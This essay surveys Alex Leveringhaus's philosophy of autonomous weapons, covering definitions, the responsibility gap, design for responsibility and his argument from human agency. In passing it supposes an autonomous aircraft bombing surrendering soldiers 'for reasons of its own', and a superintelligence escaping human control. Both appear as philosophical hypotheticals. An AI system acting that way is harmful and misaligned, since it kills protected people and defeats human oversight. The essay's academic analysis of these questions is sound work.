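# Alex Leveringhaus on the ethics of autonomous weapons

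## Leveringhaus's work and what he counts as an autonomous weapon

Alex Leveringhaus is a political philosopher at the University of Surrey who writes on the ethics of war, mainly on military intervention and new combat technology. He is best known for his work on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack a target without further human guidance once a person has programmed them. He objects to these weapons because they remove the human being who could still decide not to kill, which he calls the argument from human agency. He rejects the most familiar objection, that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the harm they do.

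Leveringhaus worked on the ethics of rescue before he turned to weapons. His doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *Killing to rescue?* (2010), defends armed intervention against governments that massacre their own people, by analogy with a bystander who kills an attacker to save the victim. His University of Surrey staff page says that Cécile Fabre and Paul Kelly supervised the doctorate. He then worked at the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict, for a time in a joint post with Delft University of Technology, and moved to Manchester on a Leverhulme fellowship before joining Surrey in January 2018.

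His book *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) dates from his years at Oxford and has five short chapters. The first introduces the debate and defends the use of just war theory, the branch of ethics concerned with when people may go to war and how they may fight. The second defines autonomous weapons, the third covers responsibility, the fourth covers human and "artificial" agency, and the fifth concludes. John Forge, who thinks it wrong to design weapons at all, reviewed the book in *Metascience* in 2017, and the publisher's page quotes him calling it "interesting and stimulating". Group Captain Mark Phelps, a Royal Air Force legal adviser, recommended it in *Air Power Review* to readers who already know some just war theory. He noted that it leaves out cyberwarfare and the philosophy of artificial intelligence, but thought Leveringhaus was right to limit himself to weapons that were close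 to completion.

### Just war theory and liability to attack

Just war theory has two parts. *Jus ad bellum* covers the decision to go to war and requires, among other things, a just cause, a proper authority and a reasonable chance of success. *Jus in bello* covers conduct during the fighting, and most of the argument about autonomous weapons is about this part. Its two most important rules are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets, and so to tell combatants (typically soldiers) from non-combatants (mostly civilians). Proportionality allows some civilian deaths, but forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain.

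Applying both rules takes judgement. In their 2014 policy paper *Robo-Wars*, Leveringhaus and Giacca give the example of a soldier who has to tell a sniper lying on the ground from a wounded man who no longer poses a threat. For proportionality, they imagine someone trying to score a civilian life at 1.5 units and an enemy tank at two. No such scale exists, and the value of destroying the tank can fall during a battle because of gains on another front.

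Killing an enemy soldier need not wrong anyone if the soldier is liable to attack, meaning that he has no moral claim against being attacked. Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) set the terms of the modern debate, holds that soldiers on both sides lose this claim because they threaten one another, whatever they are fighting for. Jeff McMahan, his chief critic, holds that a person loses it by being morally responsible for an unjust threat. On McMahan's view, a soldier who defends his country against aggression keeps his claim, and an invader who shoots him violates it.

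Leveringhaus applied both accounts to a hard case in *The moral status of combatants during military humanitarian intervention* (2012). Foreign troops enter a country to stop a massacre, and its army resists them. Most of the soldiers carrying out the massacre are culpable for it, so they are liable to attack and may not shoot back at the rescuers. But the army also contains regular soldiers who have massacred nobody and are only obeying an order to defend their state. Leveringhaus argues that they are liable too, as accomplices, because holding off the rescuers helps the killers. Similarly, a man who distracts the police while his partner robs a bank shares in the robbery, even if he is three blocks away.

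Leveringhaus also thinks they can be complicit without meaning the victims any harm. He imagines a "Patriotic Soldier" who opposes the massacre and sincerely wants only to protect his country and its culture. The soldier foresees that his resistance will let the killing go on, and for Leveringhaus that makes him complicit. This judgment requires that the soldier know of the atrocities or willfully ignore the obvious, and Leveringhaus points out that even in Khmer Rouge Cambodia many people had heard of the killing fields. It is plausible that a soldier would know about a long campaign of murder, but less plausible that a conscript would know about one in its first week.

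A liable attacker has lost the right not to be attacked, but Leveringhaus thinks child soldiers lack the moral agency needed to lose it. Intervening troops may still fire on them if the victims are numerous and the harm terrible, but this overrides a right the children still have, and the troops should accept greater risks to themselves to avoid doing so. Utilitas published the paper in 2012, in the same issue as a response from McMahan.

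In his later work on weapons, Leveringhaus sets this dispute aside. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), he follows Walzer's division between combatants and non-combatants for convenience, and treats combatant status as enough for liability. This makes his task harder, because if enemy soldiers have no claim against being killed, an objection to killing them by machine has to rest on something other than their rights.

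### The definition

When Leveringhaus began writing about autonomous weapons, campaigners were already calling for a ban, and he complained that nobody had settled what it would cover. That is still unsettled. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) compared the official definitions of states and of bodies such as NATO and the International Committee of the Red Cross. They found that the definitions stress different features, which they think hinders both understanding and agreement.

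Leveringhaus first defines a weapon as something that people have designed in order to harm another party. A butter knife can stab someone, but it isn't a weapon because nobody designed it for that. One might object that a machine gun isn't a weapon by this definition either, since a soldier only needs to put his enemy out of action and would not mind if the dead man came back to life after the war. In a note to the book's second chapter, *Autonomous Weaponry* (2016), Leveringhaus replies that harming the enemy is usually the means of disabling him rather than a side effect, and that whoever fires the gun benefits from the harm.

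Next comes the operator. Drones are "uninhabited", in the book's vocabulary, because nobody sits inside them. Leveringhaus avoids the commoner word "unmanned", which suggests that no human being is involved, when in fact somebody is flying the aircraft by remote control. How far a weapon moves from uninhabited towards unmanned depends on the operator's place in the "kill chain", the steps of an attack: observing, analysing, deciding, acting and assessing the result. He borrows three positions from the US military:

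- In the loop, the operator makes the targeting decisions.
- On the loop, the machine runs by itself after programming, but the operator stands by and can override it.
- Out of the loop, the machine runs by itself and nobody stands by.

The book counts the last two as autonomous. By 2022 Leveringhaus had narrowed his attention to weapons out of the loop.

An automated machine can also run without an operator, so Leveringhaus distinguishes automated from autonomous systems, though only as a rule of thumb. An autonomous system responds more flexibly to its surroundings. It may learn from experience, and it has more leeway in how it carries out its instructions, which makes it less predictable.

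Leveringhaus (2013), in *Much Ado About Killer Robots*, uses "operational autonomy" to mean that a machine can carry out a task without help from an operator. This does not make the machine autonomous in the way a person is. It is an agent in a thin sense, which he later called artificial agency, because it senses its environment and adjusts to it. He denies that it is a moral agent, because we cannot sensibly praise or blame a device that engineers built for a particular job. He therefore thinks we need to ask whether people may use robots to kill people, and that it is pointless to ask whether robots may do so.

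The book also sets aside superintelligence, the hypothesis that artificial intelligence may surpass its makers. Leveringhaus argues that if a superintelligence escaped human control, no army could use it, and humanity would have worse problems than autonomous weapons. If people did control it, it might help them remove the causes of war, such as competition for resources. Either way, political life would change so much that people would have to rethink its regulation from scratch. These outcomes do not cover every case, since a single state might control such a system and use it against its rivals. His reason for leaving the topic out still holds, though, because he wanted to judge programming techniques that armies could soon use, and the existing rules of war still apply to those.

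### Five systems

Leveringhaus's descriptions of these real systems date from 2013 to 2016. The last column applies his definition of an autonomous weapon to each system.

| System | Leveringhaus's description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Blows up whoever steps on it, with no operator (2013) | Operationally autonomous in a bare sense, but a mechanical device with no programme |
| Missile defence, such as Israel's Iron Dome | Senses and acts by itself, though traditionally without full autonomy in analysing and deciding (2013); carries out complex tasks without direct guidance (2016) | Automated, and close to the border |
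| Remotely piloted drone | An operator watches a video feed and issues commands by radio (2014) | Uninhabited, in the loop, not autonomous |
| SGR-A1, a Samsung sentry gun in the Korean Demilitarized Zone | Tracks and identifies targets up to 2.5 km away; under remote control, but could in principle run without it (2014) | In the loop as then used; autonomous if the operator stepped back |
| Taranis, a BAE Systems stealth aircraft | Finds and destroys radar stations unaided (2013); an unarmed test aircraft that cannot select its own targets (2014) | On the later account, neither armed nor autonomous in targeting |

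Leveringhaus makes programming part of the book's definition of an autonomous weapon because the landmine, a very old weapon, would otherwise qualify. Missile defence systems are harder to exclude. Iron Dome has all three features that the book gives for an autonomous weapon: it is uninhabited, its operators programme it beforehand, and it then performs complicated tasks without direct guidance. The remaining difference is in flexibility, which Leveringhaus concedes is a matter of degree. He also notes that such systems are legal, so a ban on everything with the three features would cover weapons that few people object to.

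Whether the SGR-A1 counts as an autonomous weapon depends on how its owners run it, so an inspector could not tell by looking at the hardware. The two accounts of Taranis conflict. In 2013 Leveringhaus presented it as a weapon under development that would attack radar stations without an operator. A year later Leveringhaus and Giacca described an unarmed aircraft flown under an operator's control, and reported the maker's assurance that a human would always be involved in any use of force. The later description is more careful, and it removes his main example of an autonomous weapon under development.

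### Who decides to attack

If the machine is not a moral agent, someone else must be making the decision to attack. Leveringhaus (2016), in *What's so bad about killer robots?*, attributes that decision to the programmer, describing such robots as "executors of targeting decisions made by their human programmers". In 2013 he had compared them to ordinary soldiers, who also act under orders rather than choosing their own targets. He remarked then that a military would be abolishing itself if it let machines decide whom to fight.

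In 2022 Leveringhaus described a weapon programmed to search for and destroy enemy tanks. The programme limits it to enemy tanks, but nobody can easily predict which tank it will attack, or where, or when. He separates the programmer's "macro" decision to send the weapon against a type of target from the machine's "micro-choice" of one target within that type, and considers the macro decision the real one.

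This works well for two tanks in an empty desert, where it makes no moral difference which one the weapon hits first. But if one of the tanks is parked beside a school, the micro-choice determines how many civilians die, and the programmer who specified "enemy tanks" never weighed those deaths against the military value of destroying that tank. He could have done so only by restricting the mission to a place and time whose surroundings he knew. Leveringhaus and Giacca had already written that proportionality calls for continuing judgement under direct human supervision, because circumstances on a battlefield keep changing. So while the programmer certainly decides that tanks are to be attacked, it is much less clear that he decides on each attack.

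The same problem affects Leveringhaus's comparison of autonomous weapons with precision-guided ones, in which his emphasis changed. The 2014 paper placed the two on a continuum, partly because an operator might make all the necessary judgements before a mission and then load the results into the robot. The idea has historical support, since weapons that find their own targets go back at least to 1943. The journalist Nic Fleming recounted in *Nature* in 2025 that the United States first used a torpedo that year that homed in on German submarines with microphones. The book keeps the continuum, and in it Leveringhaus agrees with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had raised the problem of responsibility, that autonomous weapons understood this way are not unprecedented. But he rejects Sparrow's further claim that they are philosophically interesting only if their capacities come close to those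 of humans.

In the abstract of his 2021 chapter in the collection *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, which the University of Surrey reproduces, Leveringhaus denies that autonomous weapons are "on a par with precision weaponry" and finds them morally problematic for that reason. His 2022 chapter suggests why. The user of a guided missile picks the target and relies on the guidance to hit it, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon picks a category of target and accepts that he cannot foresee the rest. This is compatible with placing both kinds of weapon on one continuum, since things on a continuum can lie far apart, and Leveringhaus and Giacca had warned in 2014 that small differences in degree can have major ethical consequences. But he seems to give unpredictability more weight than he did before.

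## A machine kills the wrong people: who is responsible?

Suppose an air force lawfully sends an autonomous aircraft to patrol a region and attack enemy troops. The aircraft comes across a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender, and it bombs them. The law of war protects soldiers who surrender, so a pilot who knowingly did this would face trial for a war crime. But the aircraft had no pilot, and nobody at the base foresaw the attack.

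The case comes from Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). In his version, the aircraft knows that the soldiers are surrendering and bombs them for reasons of its own, perhaps to avoid the cost of guarding prisoners or to frighten other troops. Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) describes a version in which the aircraft mistakes the soldiers for legitimate targets. Much of the disagreement about responsibility depends on which of these two machines people have in mind.

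### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow's first premise is that a war is just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks we owe this to our enemies as a minimal form of respect, and that otherwise we treat them like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. Responsibility also matters in practice, because courts cannot prosecute war crimes without identifying who committed them. Sparrow accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents in war, and he objects to a weapon only if it typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

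His second premise is that nobody is fairly responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon does. He defends it by ruling out the candidates:

- **The programmer** is at fault if he was negligent. But he may have warned the buyers that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case they take on the responsibility by using it. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience may make choices that its programmer neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming him to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
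- **The commander** accepted the risk when he ordered the mission, and this is the answer that armies prefer. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it. He would be taking the blame for a decision that he did not control.
- **The machine** could be responsible only if we could punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires a capacity to suffer. If we punished such a machine and then found that it was innocent, we would have to feel that we had done it a serious wrong. A machine like that would be a moral person, and an army would gain nothing morally by sending it to die in place of human soldiers.

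Sparrow concludes that using these weapons is unethical. An army could declare the commander responsible for what they do, but this would be unfair to the commander. His closest comparison is with child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but understand too little to be responsible themselves.

Sparrow also concedes that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that nobody can reliably predict what it will do, using it may be close enough to firing long-range artillery. An officer who orders a bombardment knows that some shells will land off target, and he is responsible for the people they kill. Leveringhaus's weapons are autonomous only in this limited sense, since they just carry out a person's targeting decision. So he and Sparrow disagree less than they appear to, because Sparrow's argument is strongest against machines that form their own purposes,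 which Leveringhaus is not writing about.

### Leveringhaus's four replies

In his 2022 chapter, Leveringhaus calls the responsibility gap a powerful idea that "can be debunked relatively easily". He gives four replies, some better than others.

Leveringhaus argues that responsibility looks forward as well as back. An officer can be responsible for supervising a machine before anything has gone wrong, and Leveringhaus doubts that a gap in backward-looking responsibility is enough to make a responsibility gap. He admits that this kind of responsibility suits weapons with a human on the loop better than those with a human out of the loop. It also does little for the families of the dead soldiers, who are asking about something that has already happened. It is more useful as advice to armies, because an officer who neglected his duty to watch the aircraft has done something definite that others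 can blame him for.

Another reply challenges Sparrow's first premise. Some philosophers, following Aquinas, judge a killing by the killer's intentions. Others judge it by whether the target was liable to attack. On the second view, an agent whom nobody could hold responsible may still be allowed to kill a liable target, so permission to kill does not depend on having someone to blame. This is plausible for enemy troops in battle. But surrendering soldiers no longer pose a threat and are not liable, and neither are civilians. The reply therefore does not cover the deaths for which people most want someone to answer.

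Leveringhaus also points out that states fight wars and can pay for the damage. His example is Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who left his base in Afghanistan without permission, went on a shooting rampage, and later faced charges of murdering seventeen civilians. The United States compensated those affected, even though Bales had acted on his own and outside the chain of command. This shows that a state can take responsibility for killings it never ordered. The case is a poor model for a responsibility gap, though, because there was an obvious person to blame and prosecute. After an attack by an autonomous aircraft, the victims' families might receive compensation without anyone being tried.

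Leveringhaus's best reply is that the people who launch the aircraft knowingly impose a risk on everyone in the area. Its programmer cannot know what it will do at a given moment, but he and his superiors know that it is likely to do things they have not foreseen, and that in the worst case it will use force against the wrong people. Leveringhaus finds it counterintuitive that they should launch it anyway and bear no responsibility for the results. He considers separately, in his case against deploying these weapons, whether the risk was reasonable or reckless.

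As an invented example, suppose the aircraft misidentifies its target on 1 sortie in 200, and the air force flies 400 independent sorties. The expected number of errors is 400 × 1/200 = 2. The chance that every sortie goes well is (199/200)^400, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one error is about 87%. A general who approves all 400 cannot reasonably say that he did not expect a wrongful attack, even though he could not have predicted which sortie would go wrong.

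Suppose 40 officers below him each order ten of the sorties. Each officer has about a 5% chance of at least one error, so on average 38 of the 40 will never have a wrongful attack to explain. All 40 took the same risk, so if we blame only the officers whose sorties went wrong, we are blaming them partly for their luck. We could instead blame all 40 equally, but then we would be blaming them for the risk and not for the deaths.

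### Responsibility for a risk and responsibility for a death

Himmelreich accepts Sparrow's assumption that people are responsible only for what they control. By his definition, a commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen if he gave a certain order and would not happen if he did not. A commander who orders an aircraft to bomb a particular compound therefore controls whether the compound is bombed. A commander who orders it to patrol a region does not control whether it bombs a particular column of soldiers, because in a slightly different situation it might have bombed something else or nothing. The commander does control a "probabilistic outcome", which is that the aircraft is on patrol and may or may not bomb something. Himmelreich concludes that the commander is answerable for taking this risk and not, strictly speaking, for the bombing.

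To support this point, Himmelreich describes a killer who has two captives and a machine that will kill one of them at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but he is obviously responsible for the death. This comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the killer wants someone dead and is certain to succeed. Himmelreich recognises the difference in intention and adds a second case, in which the head of a mountain rescue team orders a dangerous rescue and both the injured climber and a ranger die. The team leader has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise, but is to blame only if the decision was negligent or reckless.

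The rescue is much closer to the case of the aircraft. If Himmelreich is right, the soldiers' relatives can find out who launched the aircraft and why. They cannot find out why anyone wanted to bomb these particular soldiers, because nobody did. That is less than Sparrow asks for, but the relatives of someone killed by a stray shell are in the same position, and in that case Sparrow is content to hold the commander responsible. So Leveringhaus's reply about risk seems to show that someone must answer for the attack, but it does not show that anyone is to blame for it.

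Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible. They compare weapons to bridges. A bridge has to meet a required level of reliability, which they call its tolerance level and which balances the cost of building it against the harm if it fails. If the engineers and inspectors do their jobs, and a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years sweeps the bridge away, the deaths are nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller think the same could be true of a weapon that attacked, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. The weapon must put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. If an army met both conditions, the remaining deaths would be tragic and would infringe the victims' rights, but there would be a "blameworthiness gap", meaning that nobody was to blame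 for them.

They also note that for some technologies a single failure cannot show whether the product meets its standard. One patient's hallucinations do not show that a malaria drug is worse than it should be. A court would face the same difficulty in the invented example. Suppose the required standard is 1 error in 1,000 sorties, and the aircraft has made two errors in 400. An aircraft that met the standard would still have about a 6% chance of doing at least that badly. The errors would justify an investigation, but they would not prove that anyone had supplied or approved a substandard weapon.

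In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Robillard (2017) thinks Sparrow's machine is incoherent because it makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. He thinks an autonomous weapon is either a social institution in physical form, whose failures raise the familiar problems of collective action, or a genuine agent, which bears responsibility and also has rights or interests. Leveringhaus's description of these weapons as executors of human decisions fits the first option. Child soldiers are a difficulty for Robillard, though, because children make decisions for which they are not fully responsible.

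Simpson and Müller have a better answer to Sparrow's comparison. They think that when child soldiers kill, the adults who armed and led them are clearly responsible. Similarly, it is negligent to let a learner driver take a car out alone, even if he is nearly competent. By the same reasoning, a commander cannot escape responsibility by pointing out that his robot was nearly autonomous.

### Blame after Nuremberg

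In a 2016 chapter on drones and automated targeting, Leveringhaus used the Nuremberg trials of Nazi war criminals as a guide to which individuals we can blame. De Greef and Leveringhaus (2015) explain in *Design for responsibility* that before Nuremberg, a soldier could escape blame by proving that his superiors had duly authorised his orders. Afterwards, he also had to meet two conditions. For "moral perception", he had to show that he thought the order legitimate and could not have learned the facts that made it wrong. For "moral choice", he had to show that he could not avoid carrying it out.

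If a drone pilot's screen shows soldiers with their hands up and he fires, he fails the test of moral perception. He may have an excuse if the picture was poor or the software had filtered out the relevant images. De Greef and Leveringhaus worry that the technology can weaken individual responsibility by limiting what operators know.

The programmer of an autonomous weapon is in a different position because he does not see the target. In the 2016 chapter, Leveringhaus assumes that programmers, like pilots, know the rules and may not deliberately programme a drone to attack civilian areas. He borrows Christopher Coker's term "warrior geek" for someone who can programme a complex machine while remaining insulated from the havoc it causes. Leveringhaus recommends sound training in law and ethics. This would help the programmer with decisions he makes before launch, such as whether the error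 rate is tolerable or the area too crowded, and we can fairly blame him for getting those wrong. But training cannot let him see a surrender that happens after the aircraft has left.

### Long causal chains

In a 2017 blog post for the International Committee of the Red Cross, *Distance, weapons technology and humanity in armed conflict*, Leveringhaus raised a worry that is hard to reconcile with his confidence of 2022. Many people contribute to a modern attack, he wrote, so if it turns out to be a war crime, it may be difficult to establish who did what. Even if investigators could, each person might have done too little to be responsible for the crime. He thought this morally serious, because we owe it to victims to hold someone responsible.

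In practice, an engineer may set an autonomous weapon's threshold for identifying a target, a tester certify its error rate, a staff officer choose the area and a commander sign the order. Each relies on the others, and none of them alone decided to impose the whole risk. This is a responsibility gap, but autonomy does not cause it, since a large bureaucracy could produce one with ordinary bombers. Leveringhaus can therefore consistently say that autonomous weapons create no special gap, but he cannot so easily rely on "those who deployed the weapon" to fill this one.

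Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, is more optimistic about the same hierarchy. He regards the chain of command as a system for distributing responsibility, so that we can attribute a weapon's actions to its creators and to their civilian and military superiors. The disagreement is partly about whether people's responsibility shrinks when they share it. Leveringhaus's example of the bank robber's accomplice suggests that it need not. But the accomplice knows about the robbery, whereas the tester who certified the aircraft knew of no crime and had no reason to think his work would lead to one.

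More recently, Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), argues that any accountability gap results from an institution's choice or negligence. He warns that senior leaders can claim they lacked knowledge or control, which shifts accountability down to operators and weakens it at the top. He prefers the navy's rule, under which a captain loses her command if her crew negligently causes a collision, even if she was asleep in her cabin, because responsibility comes with the post. This is a good rule for deciding who should lose a job, but it is less suited to war crimes trials, where a conviction should depend on what the defendant knew and did. It also does not remove Sparrow's worry about punishing officers unfairly.

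### Design for responsibility

As a practical solution, Leveringhaus proposes building weapons and organising armies so that it is clear who is responsible before anything goes wrong. He worked on this with Tjerk de Greef, a researcher at Delft University of Technology who studies how people and machines work together. They first presented the idea in a conference paper, *Safeguarding moral perception and responsibility via a partnership approach* (de Greef and Leveringhaus, 2013), and developed it in their 2015 article.

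In their proposal, the operator and the machine each interpret the same situation, and the system compares the two interpretations. The machine may detect something the operator has missed, and a disagreement gives the operator a reason to stop and think. The proposal also includes "working agreements" that state in advance who does what. An operator might let the machine identify objects with clear signatures, such as radar installations, and keep the ambiguous ones for himself. He is responsible for the terms of the agreement.

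In the case of the surrendering soldiers, the machine might classify the column as hostile while the operator sees that the men have dropped their weapons. If he attacks anyway, he has no excuse. There is little evidence that this would work in practice. De Greef had tried out working agreements with eight navy officers, who liked the division of labour, especially when they had to decide under pressure. Some accepted the machine's interpretation even when they did not fully agree with it, which could reflect good teamwork or too much deference.

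Sparrow had already pointed out that if a pilot relies on a computer to tell friend from foe and the computer is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible for firing. Speed is another problem. De Greef and Leveringhaus describe a missile that appears on a ship's horizon 30 kilometres away and travels at 300 metres a second, leaving the crew 100 seconds before impact. They note that many navies let last-resort guns work without an operator for this reason. These guns shoot at missiles, so they are unlikely to fire on a column of surrendering soldiers, but a partnership that depends on a person having time to think will not suit every weapon.

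In their 2014 policy paper, Leveringhaus and Giacca also recommended to armies and manufacturers that operators be able to override a robot at any stage, which would rule out weapons that are truly out of the loop. They suggested that robots could carry "black boxes" that record what they do, to help prosecutors. They said armies should assign responsibility for each weapon to an individual or group within the chain of command.

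A recorder would help to establish whether the aircraft misread the scene or someone gave it bad instructions. But as Filler points out, tracing a decision doesn't ensure that a person must answer for it. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. This would partly answer Sparrow's complaint, since an officer who has volunteered has less reason to call the arrangement unfair. A named individual also seems better than a named group, whose members could again each say that they had contributed too little to be held responsible. But that individual would need to know the aircraft's error rate and have the authority to ground it, or they would just be a scapegoat.

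## A soldier may decline to shoot: the argument from human agency

Michael Walzer collected accounts by several soldiers who could have shot an enemy but did not want to. Robert Graves, a British officer sniping in the First World War, saw through his telescopic sight a German taking a bath about 700 yards away. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, did not fire at a man who ran along a trench half dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Neither enemy had surrendered, so the law of war allowed Graves and Orwell to kill them.

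Walzer calls a defenceless enemy a "naked soldier". In his 2017 post for the ICRC, Leveringhaus takes from Walzer the idea that soldiers who share the same dangers have developed norms against killing such an enemy. He wonders whether these norms can survive when one side fights from thousands of miles away. His own argument depends only on the fact that a soldier who may kill can also decide not to, and not on any such norm.

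### The argument in steps

Leveringhaus did not always think this point counted against autonomous weapons. In 2013 Leveringhaus rejected every version of the complaint that machines should not decide about life and death, partly because soldiers don't choose their targets either. A year later, Leveringhaus and Giacca observed that mercy, pity or abhorrence can stop a soldier from pulling the trigger, whereas a robot will shoot if someone has programmed it to. He developed the point in the fourth chapter of his book and in *What's so bad about killer robots?*, which appeared online in 2016 and in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* in 2018. As Leveringhaus restated it in 2022, the argument runs roughly as follows:

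1. Assume that an autonomous weapon identifies legitimate targets perfectly.
2. A soldier with orders to kill a legitimate target can refuse until the moment he fires.
3. Refusing is sometimes the better thing to do, even when killing is permissible.
4. A weapon out of the loop will kill once it has selected a human target, and nobody is there to reconsider.
5. Replacing the soldier with the weapon therefore loses something of moral value, even if the weapon kills only people whom the soldier was allowed to kill.
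6. Anyone who wants to replace him has to show that the benefits are great enough to justify this loss.

Leveringhaus doesn't believe the first step is true of any real machine. He assumes it because an objection about mistakes would disappear if engineers removed the mistakes. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First* similarly advises campaigners to rely on the principle that humans should make life and death decisions, because it is less open to "technological fixes".

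The argument also uses "human agency" narrowly, to mean the ability to refuse an order. Writers disagree about whether to call machines agents, as Leveringhaus does with his term "artificial agency". *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) objects that only science-fiction machines would have agency in the full sense, while Misselhorn (2024), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, defends calling artificial systems agents. Leveringhaus can leave this open, because his argument requires only that the machine cannot refuse.

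### How often do soldiers hold their fire?

Leveringhaus says that soldiers have often failed to engage the enemy when ordered to, but he gives no figures. The best-known figures come from S.L.A. Marshall, an American army historian, who claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that only about 15 to 25% of American riflemen in the Second World War fired their weapons in combat. Historians dispute this. Roger Spiller reported in 1988 that Marshall's surviving notes contained no sign of the statistics, and that an officer who had accompanied Marshall could not remember him asking soldiers whether they had fired.

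Even a reliable figure for how many soldiers held their fire would not show how many did so out of mercy, because a rifleman may also hold his fire when he is frightened, cannot see a target, or does not want to reveal his position. Memoirs are better evidence because the writers give their reasons, but they show only that soldiers sometimes spare an enemy out of fellow feeling, not how often. Graves's story also shows that one man's refusal may save nobody if the next man is willing to shoot.

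### Mercy without a right to it

Leveringhaus first challenges his own argument by asking why anyone should regret that a machine cannot spare enemy combatants if, as he assumes, they have no moral claim against being killed. He answers that morality involves more than rights. A combatant may have done nothing in particular and be in the wrong place at the wrong time, and killing him is rarely desirable even when it is permissible. This seems right. A creditor who forgives a poor man's debt does something good, although the debtor had no right to forgiveness, and we would lose something if nobody could forgive a debt.

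An appeal to human dignity would give Leveringhaus a stronger conclusion, and it often appears alongside the argument from agency. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which reports on a meeting of experts he took part in in Geneva in August 2017, describes concerns about human agency and dignity as closely linked. But Leveringhaus separates the two because he doubts that killing by machine violates the dignity of combatants in any distinctive way.

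In his 2022 chapter, Leveringhaus imagines a programmer called Tam. If Tam sends an autonomous weapon to kill civilians, he violates their dignity, just as he would by bombing them himself. If he sends it to kill enemy combatants, he decides that combatants are to die, and the machine selects which ones. Critics might say that the machine's selection violates the combatants' dignity. Leveringhaus compares it to mortar fire on enemy positions. A shell may kill any of the soldiers there or none, and we may never know why it killed one man and not his neighbour. He argues that if this does not violate the dead man's dignity, neither does the machine's selection.

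A critic could reply that the mortar crew at least understand what death is. Leveringhaus answers with NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo in 1999, in which pilots flew at 15,000 feet, released their bombs at given coordinates and never saw their targets. He doubts that the value of human life was at the front of their minds. So if dignity requires the killer to appreciate the value of the life he is taking, much of modern warfare already violates it.

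### Two defences of respect

Sparrow raised the problem of responsibility in 2007 and later developed a different objection. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow 2016) starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person, in a relationship between one human being and another. If the robot does the killing, this relationship is missing. But Sparrow admits that the robot may only be a tool. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know whom he will kill either. If he can still stand in the right relationship to his victims, so can an officer who launches a robot.

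Sparrow therefore turns to the attitude that using robots expresses. Mutilating a corpse is a war crime because it shows contempt for the dead man, even though he doesn't suffer, and what counts as contempt depends partly on convention. Sparrow cites a survey in which many people were hostile to letting robots kill, and takes this as evidence that people regard such killing as treating someone like vermin. This argument avoids the mortar comparison, since two weapons can do the same physical harm while their use expresses different attitudes. However, Sparrow concedes that a case resting on convention is weaker than critics of these weapons would like. Conventions may change as people get used to robots, and Leveringhaus warns that disgust, or the "Yuck factor", is an unreliable guide to ethics.

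In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins offer another defence, challenging the premise that combatants have no claim against being killed. They think soldiers give up this claim only towards people who can bear moral duties and understand the value of a life. A client who lets her accountant read her financial records has not allowed him to send them to another firm. Similarly, an officer who may kill his enemy may not pass that permission to a machine. On their view, a missile officer differs from a robot, however far he is from his target, because he can still think seriously about what he is doing.

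If Skerker and his colleagues are right, being killed by a robot violates a soldier's rights, which is a much more serious charge than Leveringhaus makes. But they accept that sending sadistic sociopaths against a soldier would also wrong him, so their account awkwardly implies that whether a lawful shot violates his rights can depend on the psychology of the person who fires it. They also grant that an unsophisticated weapon is just a means by which a human being kills. Leveringhaus describes all autonomous weapons as executors of human decisions, so he could say that none of them receives a permission from anyone. Skerker and his colleagues would reply that a sophisticated machine does its own targeting even though it is not a moral agent. The dispute is then whether selecting one person within a category counts as targeting him. Because a mortar shell doesn't select anyone, the mortar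 comparison doesn't settle that question.

### Distance and the chance to reconsider

The second challenge Leveringhaus raises is that existing weapons may already have removed the choice he wants to protect. In his ICRC post, he distinguishes four senses of distance in war. The last column of the table shows what each means for someone who has second thoughts.

| Distance | Leveringhaus's example | Can the person still change his mind? |
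|---|---|---|
| Geographical | A drone operator thousands of miles from his target | Yes, while he controls the weapon |
| Psychological | Nazi officials who, in Hannah Arendt's view, saw mass murder as getting on with a job | Yes, but he is less likely to want to |
| Causal | A programmer whose robot carries out every later step of the attack | Only if he can still stop one of those steps |
| Temporal | A landmine that kills someone twenty years after a soldier buried it | Only if someone goes back and removes it |

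These kinds of distance do not always occur together. The killers in the Rwandan genocide of 1994 stood next to neighbours whom they called cockroaches, while some drone operators suffer post-traumatic stress over people on the other side of the world. Leveringhaus thinks causal and temporal distance are the kinds that make it hard to change one's mind about killing.

A general who orders an attack on enemy tanks is causally distant from it, but he can call it off by radio. A long delay gives people more time to reconsider, provided they can still act on a change of mind. So the real obstacle is that the weapon cannot be recalled, and delay makes this worse because more can change in the meantime.

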